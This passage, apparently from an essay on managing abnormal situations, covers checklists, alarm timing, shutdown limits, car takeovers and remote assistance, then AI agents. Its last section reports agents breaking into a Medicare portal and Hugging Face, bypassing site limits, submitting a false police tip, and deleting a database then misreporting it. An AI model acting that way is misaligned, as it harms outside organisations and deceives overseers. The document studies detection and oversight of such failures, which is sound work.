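- keeping the right amount of water in the reactor system

For each function, a short series of yes-or-no questions about instrument readings leads to a colour. Green means the function is safe, and red means it is in extreme danger. The crew interrupts whatever it is doing to deal with any red functions, starting with the highest on the list. Operators can therefore restore cooling before they have found the leak.

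Checking vital functions does not remove the need for diagnosis. If a tube bursts inside a steam generator, the crew has to find out which generator is leaking and isolate it, or radioactive water may escape. The Westinghouse procedures therefore combine these checks with event-based instructions for known accidents. A symptom can also be false, as when the drum's level sensor reads too high. Designers choose the functions, limits and instruments in advance, so they still have to foresee how the measurements could go wrong, even if they don't have to foresee every fault.

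Aviation relies more on event-based checklists. If an aircraft rolled or turned by itself, pilots using several of the 11 handbooks had to work out the cause before they could choose a checklist. Only two handbooks had a checklist for the symptom itself. Burian proposed studying a single checklist whose first actions would require no diagnosis.

### Qantas 32: dozens of messages and no single checklist

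On 4 November 2010, an engine burst on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 climbing through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. Fragments cut through the wing and damaged several systems (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia*, 2013). The cockpit screens showed dozens of failure messages, each with its own procedure, but no checklist described the combination.

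The crew flew a holding pattern near Singapore with the autopilot on and worked through the procedures for 50 minutes. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the second officer meanwhile went into the cabin to look at the damage and saw fuel streaming from under the wing. The pilots then tested how well they could control the aircraft, first at holding speed and again at approach speed. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response* reports that they landed safely, although the aircraft was 50 tonnes over its maximum landing weight and only one engine could provide reverse thrust.

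The event-based procedures helped the crew deal with individual failures but could not show whether the aircraft as a whole was fit to land. The pilots also had to judge which instructions to follow, and they decided against transferring fuel between tanks when they no longer trusted the damaged fuel system. Testing the controls was closer to the symptom-based approach, because it checked a vital function directly, without requiring the crew to understand every failure. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later described a similar change in his thinking, from tracking failures to asking what still worked. He was looking back on a success, and the official report can't confirm his account. His website, QF32 (2013), points out that the investigators recorded what the pilots did but not why.

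Qantas 32 does not show that crews should generally finish their checklists before landing. The pilots of Swissair 111 would have died in the holding pattern if they had tried to. On the Qantas A380, investigators found signs of a brief fire in a fuel tank, which had gone out by itself without the crew knowing about it. The crew also had time to spare and five pilots in the cockpit instead of the usual two, so one could leave to inspect the damage while others read the checklists and flew. The same method may be too much for two pilots.

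### Familiar faults at unfamiliar moments

A fault is harder to handle when pilots do not expect it, even if it has a good checklist. Casner, Geven and Williams showed this in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). They put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them three events from their regular training: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the events both in the familiar training form and in a less predictable form, as they might occur on a real flight.

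*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that all 18 pilots responded correctly to abnormal events presented in a familiar form. When the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely between pilots. The researchers concluded that the pilots had practised carrying out the response but had little practice in recognising the event and choosing what to do. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is a stall can skip both steps.

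The comparison is convincing because the same pilots flew both versions, so lack of skill in the basic manoeuvres can't explain the difference. But the unexpected versions differed from training in their circumstances as well as in coming without warning, and the study does not fully separate the two effects. It also took place in a simulator, where pilots always partly expect problems, so the effect could be larger on an ordinary flight. In Landman's later experiment, pilots whose practice had been unpredictable made far more successful landings, which suggests a remedy for the weakness Casner and colleagues found.

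A study by Gillen, described by Flight Safety Foundation, also found that targeted training helped startled crews. In a high-altitude scenario, success depended most on identifying the problem, and the situation tended to worsen quickly for crews that made a wrong decision at the start. At low altitude, managing time mattered more. Training that teaches only the correct control movements leaves out both skills.

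### Simulators, drills and near misses

To fit in the manoeuvres that regulators require, instructors in routine simulator sessions often present one malfunction after another and reset the simulator before the crew has dealt with the consequences. Burian and colleagues report that crews rarely, if ever, meet a simulated fault that has no checklist, or one that remains after they have completed the checklist correctly. Some simulators can't keep a warning light on after the crew has taken the correct steps. The instructor also has to play the air traffic controller, the cabin crew and the mechanics while running the session, so pilots get little practice coordinating with them.

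Airlines could change some of this without buying new equipment. An instructor can vary the order and timing of the faults, let a scenario run to the landing, or make a checklist fail. Crews can put on their smoke masks instead of pretending to. All of this takes time, and most airlines treat the number of training days as fixed because pilots in training are not flying passengers. Each open-ended scenario therefore replaces several short exercises. Replacing all the short exercises would be a mistake, since they are probably one reason crews handle textbook emergencies well.

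Practising a fault can be worthwhile even if that fault rarely appears in accident records. Flight Safety Foundation observes that recent accidents have tended to involve highly unusual events, unlike the engine failures and fires that pilots routinely practise. We would expect this pattern if the practice works, because the practised faults would rarely end in accidents and most of the remaining accidents would involve something else.

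Near misses can reveal faults in procedures and give trainers scenarios that no designer would have invented. In one case, a crew discovered in the air that a checklist described an alert as a maintenance matter with no effect on the flight, while another company document said the aircraft must not take off. When pilots report such contradictions, the airline can correct them before they contribute to an accident. Companies should also ask about emergencies that ended well, because the crew may have succeeded by luck or by ignoring a bad procedure.

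### The CCPS's eight tools

The process industries treat procedures and training as two parts of a larger programme. *Guidelines for managing abnormal situations* (2023), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), lists eight groups of tools in its table of contents. The examples in the table apply these tools to the Toledo refinery fire.

| Tool | What it covers | How it could have applied at Toledo |
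|---|---|---|
| Predictive hazard identification | Working out in advance what could go wrong | Ask where liquid would go if it entered the bypassed gas plant |
| Process control systems | Trends, alarms, data analysis and diagnostic software | Show the flow into the gas plant beside the flow out |
| Policies and administrative procedures | What the company expects, and how it measures performance | Define an overfilling drum as an abnormal situation |
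| Operating procedures | Normal, emergency and transient operation, such as start-up | Write down the response to a high level in the naphtha drum |
| Training and drills | Practice in recognising and handling upsets | Rehearse an overflow into the fuel gas drum |
| Ergonomics and other human factors | Screens, control-room design and teamwork | Have a colleague check the diagnosis while others respond to alarms |
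| Learning from incidents | Investigating upsets and sharing the results | Tell operators about the similar overflow in 2019 |
| Change management | Reviewing changes to equipment and staffing, and checking before start-up | Tell operators that the new sensor's overflow point was 69% |

The tools depend on one another. A drill is of little use if the procedure is wrong, and a correct procedure goes out of date when someone replaces a sensor. *Managing Abnormal Situations* (2023), a conference paper on the book, records the ASM Consortium's concern that companies often adopt improvements piecemeal and rely too much on new technology alone. At Toledo, for example, a better alarm system would not have told the operators about the sensor or the earlier overflow.

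AIChE describes 35 short case studies in the book and five online training modules. A trainer uses the modules to take a team through an abnormal situation step by step, and the team discusses the diagnosis, the response and how the case applies to its own plant. This costs far less than a simulator and can be done in any meeting room. The team practises reasoning about unfamiliar faults, but not while alarms sound every few seconds.

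### Do more procedures make operators worse at improvising?

In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that "if-then" checklists will become less adequate as aircraft grow more complex, because nobody can list every state an advanced aircraft might be in. Combinations of faults multiply as quickly for checklists as for diagnostic software. Covering every pair of the 383 conditions in the largest handbook would take another 73,153 checklists. Crews therefore need some ability to adapt, however good their checklists are.

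Having procedures doesn't necessarily make people less able to adapt. A larger handbook takes longer to search, and the 2013 experiment suggests that constant drilling in predictable exercises can leave pilots with responses they can produce only on cue. But that experiment varied how the events appeared, not how many procedures the pilots had, so its results are evidence against predictable training more than against written procedures. A direct test would train similar crews with many or few procedures and then give both groups a fault that none of the procedures covered. Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that resilience, the ability to cope with such events, is difficult to measure and to train.

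Procedures can also make improvisation easier. The Aloha crew could adapt quickly because the pilots knew the standard steps from memory. On Qantas 32, the procedures settled many small decisions, which left the crew free to consider whether the aircraft could land. It is dangerous to improvise without understanding the fault, as the Alaska Airlines crew did with the stabiliser. Stories of successful improvisation are also a biased sample, because many people who improvised badly did not survive to tell theirs.

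The better answer to the objection is to change what some procedures contain. A company can write detailed steps for common faults and for those that leave no time to think. For everything else, it can tell operators which functions to protect, which actions they must not take and when to give up and land or shut down. Operators can then choose how to protect those functions, and the procedure still works when nobody has foreseen the fault. They need to practise using it in unpredictable situations, as with any other skill, because an operator who has never had to decide which function is in danger will find it hard to do so in an emergency.

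## Taking over, shutting down and reaching a safe state

An instruction to shut down helps only if the system has a safe state, a condition in which people can leave it without the harm growing. Operators can usually bring a refinery unit to a safe state by stopping it, which means cutting the feed, putting out the furnace and letting the equipment cool. The crude oil tower at Toledo also had a halfway state called circulation, in which no fresh oil comes in and the furnace burns lower, but oil keeps moving through the equipment.

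An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its crew has to keep it flying until it lands. The nearest safe state may be half an hour away, and the crew has to reach it with whatever systems still work.

Some systems still need attention after they stop. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down within seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat and needed cooling water for hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes passive protection, such as closing a valve or cutting the power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling, which has to keep running. Active protection depends on electricity, water and other supplies, so a single power failure can both cause an upset and disable the protection against it.

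### Is there enough time for a person?

The process safety time is the time between the start of a fault and the harm it causes if nobody acts. A person can prevent the harm only if they detect the fault, diagnose it and act early enough for the action to take effect within this time.

The fault has usually been growing for a while before an alarm sounds, so the operator gets only part of the process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate that part as follows:

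time after the alarm = (dangerous value − alarm limit) / rate of change

They call this the process safety time too, although the standard they quote defines it as starting at the failure itself. On Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the committee that maintains the standard said the committee was adding a new term because people so often misused the old one.

In the earlier drum example, the alarm sounded at 70%, liquid reached the compressor at 90%, and the fastest upset raised the level by 2 points a minute. The operator had 10 minutes to respond and needed five. Suppose the level can rise as fast as it did in Toledo's naphtha drum, about 12 points a minute. The operator now has 20 / 12 = 1.7 minutes. Lowering the alarm limit to 56% gives 2.8 minutes. Even an alarm at the drum's normal level of 50%, which would sound constantly, would give only 3.3 minutes, so no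 alarm limit gives the operator enough time.

An automatic trip can work here. If a separate sensor starts to close the feed valve when the level reaches 80%, and the valve takes 15 seconds to shut, the level rises by at most another 3 percentage points. The plant could also slow the fault down. After the fire, Toledo's new owner limited how far the valve that feeds naphtha to the gas plant can open, which cut its maximum flow from an estimated 30,000 barrels a day to about 10,000.

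Akintoye and Harrow found the same problem in the design of a real chemical plant. They simulated three faults around a distillation column: an overheating compressor, rising pressure and a falling liquid level. EEMUA's guide recommends counting an alarm as a layer of protection only if the operator has at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond. All three faults left far less time than that. The alarms could still warn operators, but the plant also needed automatic protection.

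At Toledo, naphtha reached a furnace ten minutes after the fuel gas drum's first alarm, and the operator needed six or seven of those minutes to respond. If liquid puts out a furnace flame, unburned fuel can build up to a dangerous level in less than 10 seconds, according to industry guidance quoted by the CSB. The CSB also found that in 2016 a design team may have deleted an automatic trip that would have closed the naphtha valve when the gas plant's tower was too full. The project's papers include a comment describing the trip as "good design" but treating relief valves as sufficient. Relief valves protect a tower from bursting, but they don't stop liquid from flowing out through another pipe.

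### How much credit an operator's response earns

Even with enough time, an operator will sometimes fail to respond correctly. HSE says that engineers typically assume this happens 1 time in 10 in a well-designed system. If a plant takes exceptional care over its alarms, instructions and training, and regularly checks that they still work, it may be able to claim a failure rate of 1 in 100 at best.

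Suppose a fault would wreck a compressor once every 10 years if nobody responded to the alarm. An operator who fails 1 time in 10 reduces this to once in 100 years. If the company wants no more than one such accident in 10,000 years, its other safeguards must reduce the risk another hundredfold. A second alarm on the same console would add little, because an operator too busy to answer the first will probably miss the second.

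Equipment can also make the response fail. If the operator fails 1 time in 10, and the sensor or the valve fails 1 time in 50, the whole response fails almost 12% of the time. It then reduces the risk by a factor of about 8.5 rather than 10.

A practical reason for limiting the credit to about tenfold is that an operator who responds perfectly in a quiet test may do much worse in an alarm flood. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) points out that operators are almost always busy with other tasks when an alarm sounds, and that nobody can predict what the rest of the process will be doing.

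The limit also marks a boundary in the rules. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that claims up to a tenfold reduction already needs more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary alarm. Above tenfold, the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve together count as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic trip, and must meet the standard for such systems. HSE's summary of EEMUA's guidance says what the company then has to show:

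- The alarm is independent of the process control system and of other alarms, unless those meet safety standards too.
- The operator has a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and has trained in it.
- The alarm has the highest priority, looks different from other alarms and stays in view while it is active.
- The company has stated how much work the operator will have and how well the operator will perform, and has verified both.

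The 1-in-10 figure is a planning assumption, and installing an alarm is not enough to justify it. Toledo's hazard reviews relied on operators responding to the gas plant tower's alarms, but an operator hid two of those alarms during the alarm flood.

### Why people carry on too long

Toledo's staff had hours to stop the unit before the fire. During the day shift, pressure in the crude tower passed 38 pounds per square inch, the point at which its relief valves begin to open, eleven times, including twice before 11 a.m. The new owner later wrote a procedure for when to shut the tower down or put it on circulation. The CSB concluded that following this procedure would have stopped the unit before noon, more than six hours before the fire.

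People sometimes carry on because they compare current conditions with the recent trouble instead of with normal operation. By 4:30 p.m. the tower seemed to be settling, but its pressure was still above 36 pounds per square inch, compared with 25 to 28 before the morning's trouble, so a small upset could have opened the relief valves again.

Decisions also fail to reach the people who need to know about them. The managers and engineers who decided against a shutdown that afternoon had also rejected circulation. One of them wrote a summary of the meeting but never sent it, and the night shift's operators gave no sign of knowing that the meeting had considered either option. Their coordinator told investigators that he had "never seen it operate like that" and had no technical guidance.

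At 7:48 that morning, outside operators saw that a heat exchanger's relief valve was shaking the pipes and asked the coordinator in the control room for permission to bypass the exchanger. The coordinator, who could not see the danger, agreed at 7:55. By then naphtha had been leaking for a minute, and nobody could reach the bypass valve. The pipe broke at 8:12.

At 6:27 p.m., the coordinator ordered the whole refinery to shut down after workers reported smoke from the furnaces. He called it "a very easy decision". It was easy because the evidence had become unmistakable, but the naphtha was already in the fuel system by then.

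### Stop-work authority and limits set in advance

Toledo's rules gave every worker stop-work authority, the right and responsibility to stop unsafe work. Some operators told the CSB they had used it before. Nobody used it in time that evening, because the operators thought they were dealing with a normal upset they could get under control.

Stop-work authority gives people permission to stop but leaves them to decide when. The CSB calls it a last resort, since one employee may have to contradict a group in the middle of a crisis. A limit set in advance makes it much easier to call for a stop. An operator who says "the pressure has passed 38 twice, so the procedure says we stop" doesn't have to prove that an accident is coming or take personal responsibility for the lost production.

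The pressure limit did not depend on hindsight, because the refinery already knew the pressure at which its relief valves would open. In general, though, a limit that would have prevented an accident is easy to write afterward, and the CSB does not report how often the new procedure would have stopped the unit on days that ended safely.

The more serious objection is that shutting down has its own costs and dangers. At Toledo, the emergency shutdown of the hydrotreater that morning was the right response to a large leak and made that unit safe, but it also closed the naphtha's usual route and left the crude tower unstable all day. A shutdown plan therefore has to cover connected units too. Restarting is also demanding, as the console's many alarm floods during the July start-up showed.

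These costs are a reason to do the analysis beforehand. Suppose a shutdown costs $1 million and an accident would do harm that the company values at $500 million. Shutting down is worthwhile if continuing has more than a 1 in 500 chance of causing the accident. If the shutdown itself has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing an equally bad accident, its expected cost rises by $100,000 and the threshold moves only to about 1 in 455. Operators can't tell a risk of 1 in 500 from one of 1 in 5,000 during an upset, but engineers can at least estimate the risk in advance and choose a pressure or a level to represent the threshold.

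A limit can still be too tight, causing repeated needless shutdowns that cost money, require risky restarts and tempt staff to bypass the limit. Where a halfway state such as circulation exists, operators can move to it early, at a lower cost than a full shutdown, and shut down fully only if the halfway state fails.

### Handing a car back to its driver

Partly automated cars leave much less time. A conditionally automated car drives itself until it reaches a situation it can't handle, then signals the driver to take over. The time it allows for this is called the time budget.

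The best-known summary of how long drivers need to take over is a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues. It found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) explains that each figure in that range is the average for one experimental condition, so individual drivers varied even more. The distribution also has a long tail of slow responses. A car that allowed only the average time would give many drivers too little time.

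A driver can take over quickly without being ready to drive. Researchers often measure takeover time only up to the first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way. This helps explain why takeover times are so much shorter than the 27 seconds that drivers may need to recover fully from another task. Drivers with a short time budget also tend to react faster but drive worse, so takeover time alone is a poor measure of success.

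Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and proposed adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time. In ten experiments, the takeover took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended time budget was 6 seconds longer. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 290 metres in those 8.65 seconds. The buffer may be too small, because eight of the ten experiments recommended the longest budget they had tested, or a longer one. A study that compares only 4 and 7 seconds can't show whether drivers need 12. However, requests that come too early are also a problem, since drivers may take them for false alarms.

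Most of these results come from simulators. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The drivers had to supervise the car constantly and often took over without any request. Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 of the takeovers, excluding planned manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes. In about two-thirds of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation switched off.

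In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was shorter in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the minimum came on average about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

The study shows that danger often keeps growing after a person has taken control, so a time budget that ends at the driver's first input is too short. The growing danger does not show that the drivers made things worse. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres a second has 4 seconds to collision, and a second later it has 3 if nobody has braked. We can't tell from the study what the automation would have done if it had stayed on.

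### When many cars ask for help at once

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over. If it can't continue, it should reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road. It can also request advice from a remote worker. *Advice, not control* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, reports that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They respond to requests from the cars but don't watch them continuously.

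A few workers can serve many cars if the cars need help at different times. Suppose 10 workers serve 800 cars and each question takes 30 seconds to answer. The workers can answer 20 questions a minute. If each car sends one question an hour, about 13 arrive each minute. If something makes every car send one every 10 minutes, 80 arrive each minute, four times as many as the workers can answer.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that these requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. Answers took longer, and some cars stood still at junctions with dark signals. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

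Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo points out that heavy traffic and other ordinary causes account for some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

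Accounts of the harm differ. Waymo's filing mentions two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car themselves, a count that leaves out emergency vehicles that were only delayed. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" of obstruction. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), television journalist Frances Wang reports that a member of the city's governing board showed video at a city hearing in March and described fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars.

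Stopping was safe for one uncertain car but hazardous when many stopped on the same streets. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

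Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should prompt staff to act sooner. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Like grouping related alarms, this replaces many small decisions with one. But a mistake in that decision would affect every car in the region, so it deserves more checking than an answer to a single car.

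Remote advice can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that was given incorrect information by a remote worker and then passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their remote staff step in. Without that number, outsiders can't judge whether one worker for every 43 cars is enough on an ordinary day, let alone during a power cut.

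### A temporary safe state for automated drilling

An oil well is another system that can't always just stop. Drillers pump fluid down the well partly to hold back the oil and gas in the surrounding rock, and switching off the pumps changes the pressure at the bottom. An automated drilling system that shuts down abruptly can therefore create a new problem for the person who takes over.

In 2026 Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, described research by the institute NORCE on how people can oversee drilling systems that use AI. The research considered three imagined scenarios. In one, an autonomous system acts on uncertain data and the driller can't see enough of its reasoning to step in promptly. In another, an AI system controls the pressure in the well, and the operator supervising it loses track because the display doesn't show the basis for its decisions. In the third, a planning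 tool based on a language model produces a plan with errors, and users don't understand the tool's limits.

Safe Mode Management is a proposed remedy for sudden handovers. When something unexpected happens, the system moves the operation into a temporary safe state and holds it there while the operator works out what is wrong. For example, if a fault would otherwise leave the operator two minutes to respond, the safe state might extend that to twenty.

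The scenarios illustrate possible failures but provide no evidence of how often they occur or how well the remedy works. Safe Mode Management also has to detect that something is wrong, which is difficult in the first scenario because the data are doubtful. The operator also needs to know how long the temporary state will stay safe, since a well may be stable for an hour but not for a day.

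## How AI agents fail and how people find out

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools. The user gives it a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file, and the surrounding software checks whether the agent has permission, carries out the action and returns the result. The model uses the result to choose its next action, and this repeats until the model treats the task as finished or someone stops it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls the surrounding software the harness. The harness determines which tools the model can use, and it can record every action in a trace, also called a transcript. The user may see only a short summary that the agent writes at the end.

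### Is a failing agent an abnormal situation?

An agent runs its own control loop, much like the controller that holds a drum's level. Some disturbances come from outside the agent, such as a website that is down. If one stops the agent from continuing and it asks the user for help, this is an abnormal situation in the usual sense, because the automation can't cope and a person has to step in.

An agent can also cause the disturbance itself, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX when it created the problem that its pilots had to solve. MCAS could only move one surface on the tail, so engineers could have worked out in advance what a wrong movement would do. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures before release, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions.

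The definition also fits poorly when an agent gets around a restriction. The agent has dealt with the disturbance as far as its task is concerned, but the workaround is what a person needs to stop. In several of the 2026 cases, nobody could have stepped in because the incident was over before anyone knew about it. For agents, it is therefore more useful to ask whether the agent has gone beyond what its user authorised. This is harder to judge than the level in a drum, because users rarely write down everything they don't want.

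### Errors, unwanted successes and false reports

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a supplier's prices into a spreadsheet. The agent might copy the wrong column, which is a plain error. It might find a way past a login page to get the prices, which is competent but not what the user wanted. Or it might write that it checked every price when it checked none, which is a false report. A false report may not be deliberate, since a model can be mistaken about its own work.

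A plain error often leaves a sign, such as an error message or a total that doesn't add up. Getting past the login may leave no sign in the finished work, because the prices are correct and every step succeeded. To notice it, the user would have to look at how the agent got the prices. A false report makes detection even harder because it corrupts the evidence. A user who reads only the agent's summary is like the crew at Three Mile Island, whose valve light showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that takes an action may also write the explanation and the check used to justify it.

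*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded session in which an agent worked on a set of Java programming tools for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The agent tried and failed to read a script from the wrong path, although an earlier search had shown where the script was. Later it reported that the project had no login setup for npm, a tool that installs software packages. The code it had already inspected contained that setup, just before the installation command.

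The wrong path was obvious immediately because the read failed. The claim about npm was a sentence in a report, and a user could catch it only by comparing it with the code. It was false, but it concerned the project rather than the agent's own actions, and nothing in the example suggests deception. Yan and colleagues call the wrong path an "action" incident and the npm claim a "state" incident, meaning an incorrect picture of the project or its surroundings.

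One event can combine several kinds of failure. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It then wrongly reported that the database could not be recovered. If the user had believed this, the loss could have become permanent.

### Why a late discovery costs more

An agent's early mistakes stay in the text it works from, so they can lead to more mistakes. Yan and colleagues tested whether earlier errors help to predict later ones. They used a Hawkes model, in which each event temporarily raises the expected rate of further events:

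expected error rate now = normal rate + the fading effects of earlier errors

In an invented example, an agent normally makes one error every two hours, and each error raises that rate by one error per hour, an increase that halves every 20 minutes. On average, each error directly causes about half an additional error, or almost one including the errors that later errors cause. If a person corrects the agent an hour after an error, seven-eighths of that error's direct effect has already happened.

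The researchers labelled the errors in 163 coding sessions and held out 78 of these sessions, containing 52 errors, to test the models. They also analysed a benchmark in which agents made 9,017 decisions and failed at 270. On both datasets, the models that used the history of errors predicted better than otherwise similar models that ignored it.

This evidence is early, as the error labels were provisional and the researchers had explored other versions of the analysis first. Errors may cluster because some tasks are harder than others, rather than because one error causes the next. The baseline models allowed for differences such as the repository or the scenario, but probably not for every difference in difficulty. The proposed rules for when a person should take over also assume the supervisor sees errors promptly. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that with slower detection, errors could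 accumulate before anyone takes over.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, at around 4 or 5 a.m. Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site, which belongs to the agency Services Australia.

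In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events. The last column of the table follows from the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
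| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident by looking back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the evidence had existed from the start. The failed attempt at the first agency was also a possible warning sign, since an agent researching public spending had no obvious need for restricted data. Nothing in the published sequence of events suggests that Services Australia noticed the break-in before OpenAI wrote to it.

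Slow detection explains at most 54 of the 92 days. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell the agency, and emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day, so the email waited almost 36 hours. An alarm engineer would call this an urgent alarm with the wrong priority. The agency then needed several more days to confirm the weakness and pass the news up.

According to OpenAI's email, the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach unacceptable. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised. *Australian prime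 minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes Albanese's anger at the months of delay. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review.

A week before the breach became public, OpenAI published six other reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as the first under a new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. Such a process still depends on someone noticing a problem, but it could shorten the time between an employee noticing it and the company acting on it.

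### A false tip and other workarounds

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page had a tip form, and the model filled it in as if it might have information about a killing.

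The website's filter marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. This prevented most of the harm but did not lead to an investigation, because websites receive spam all the time. Police learned what had happened only when Anthropic told them, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates to 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip.

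The false tip resembles an unwanted success. The agent followed its instructions literally, and they did not require it to stop before submitting anything to a real organisation. The tip was not a false report in the sense used above, because the agent was not describing its work to a supervisor.

Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after informing the police. The paper groups the problems the company had seen into four categories. Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for reading webpages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

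Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Blocked actions are therefore important to watch. An agent's equivalent of a plant's alarm limit might be a refused login or a payment page, followed by another attempt at the same goal.

The examples came from ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some failures, according to the same summary. But people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so a company can't rely on every user to write perfect instructions.

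*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the cases it had identified had minimal effects in the real world. It also reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make such cases less likely and has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Outsiders can't easily check the claim about minimal effects because Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations and other details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

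### Looking for four incidents in 481 million transcripts

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it broke into several outside computers over five days, apparently looking for answers to the test it was taking. Fortune (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access and found three in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems.

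Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had done the same in January. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

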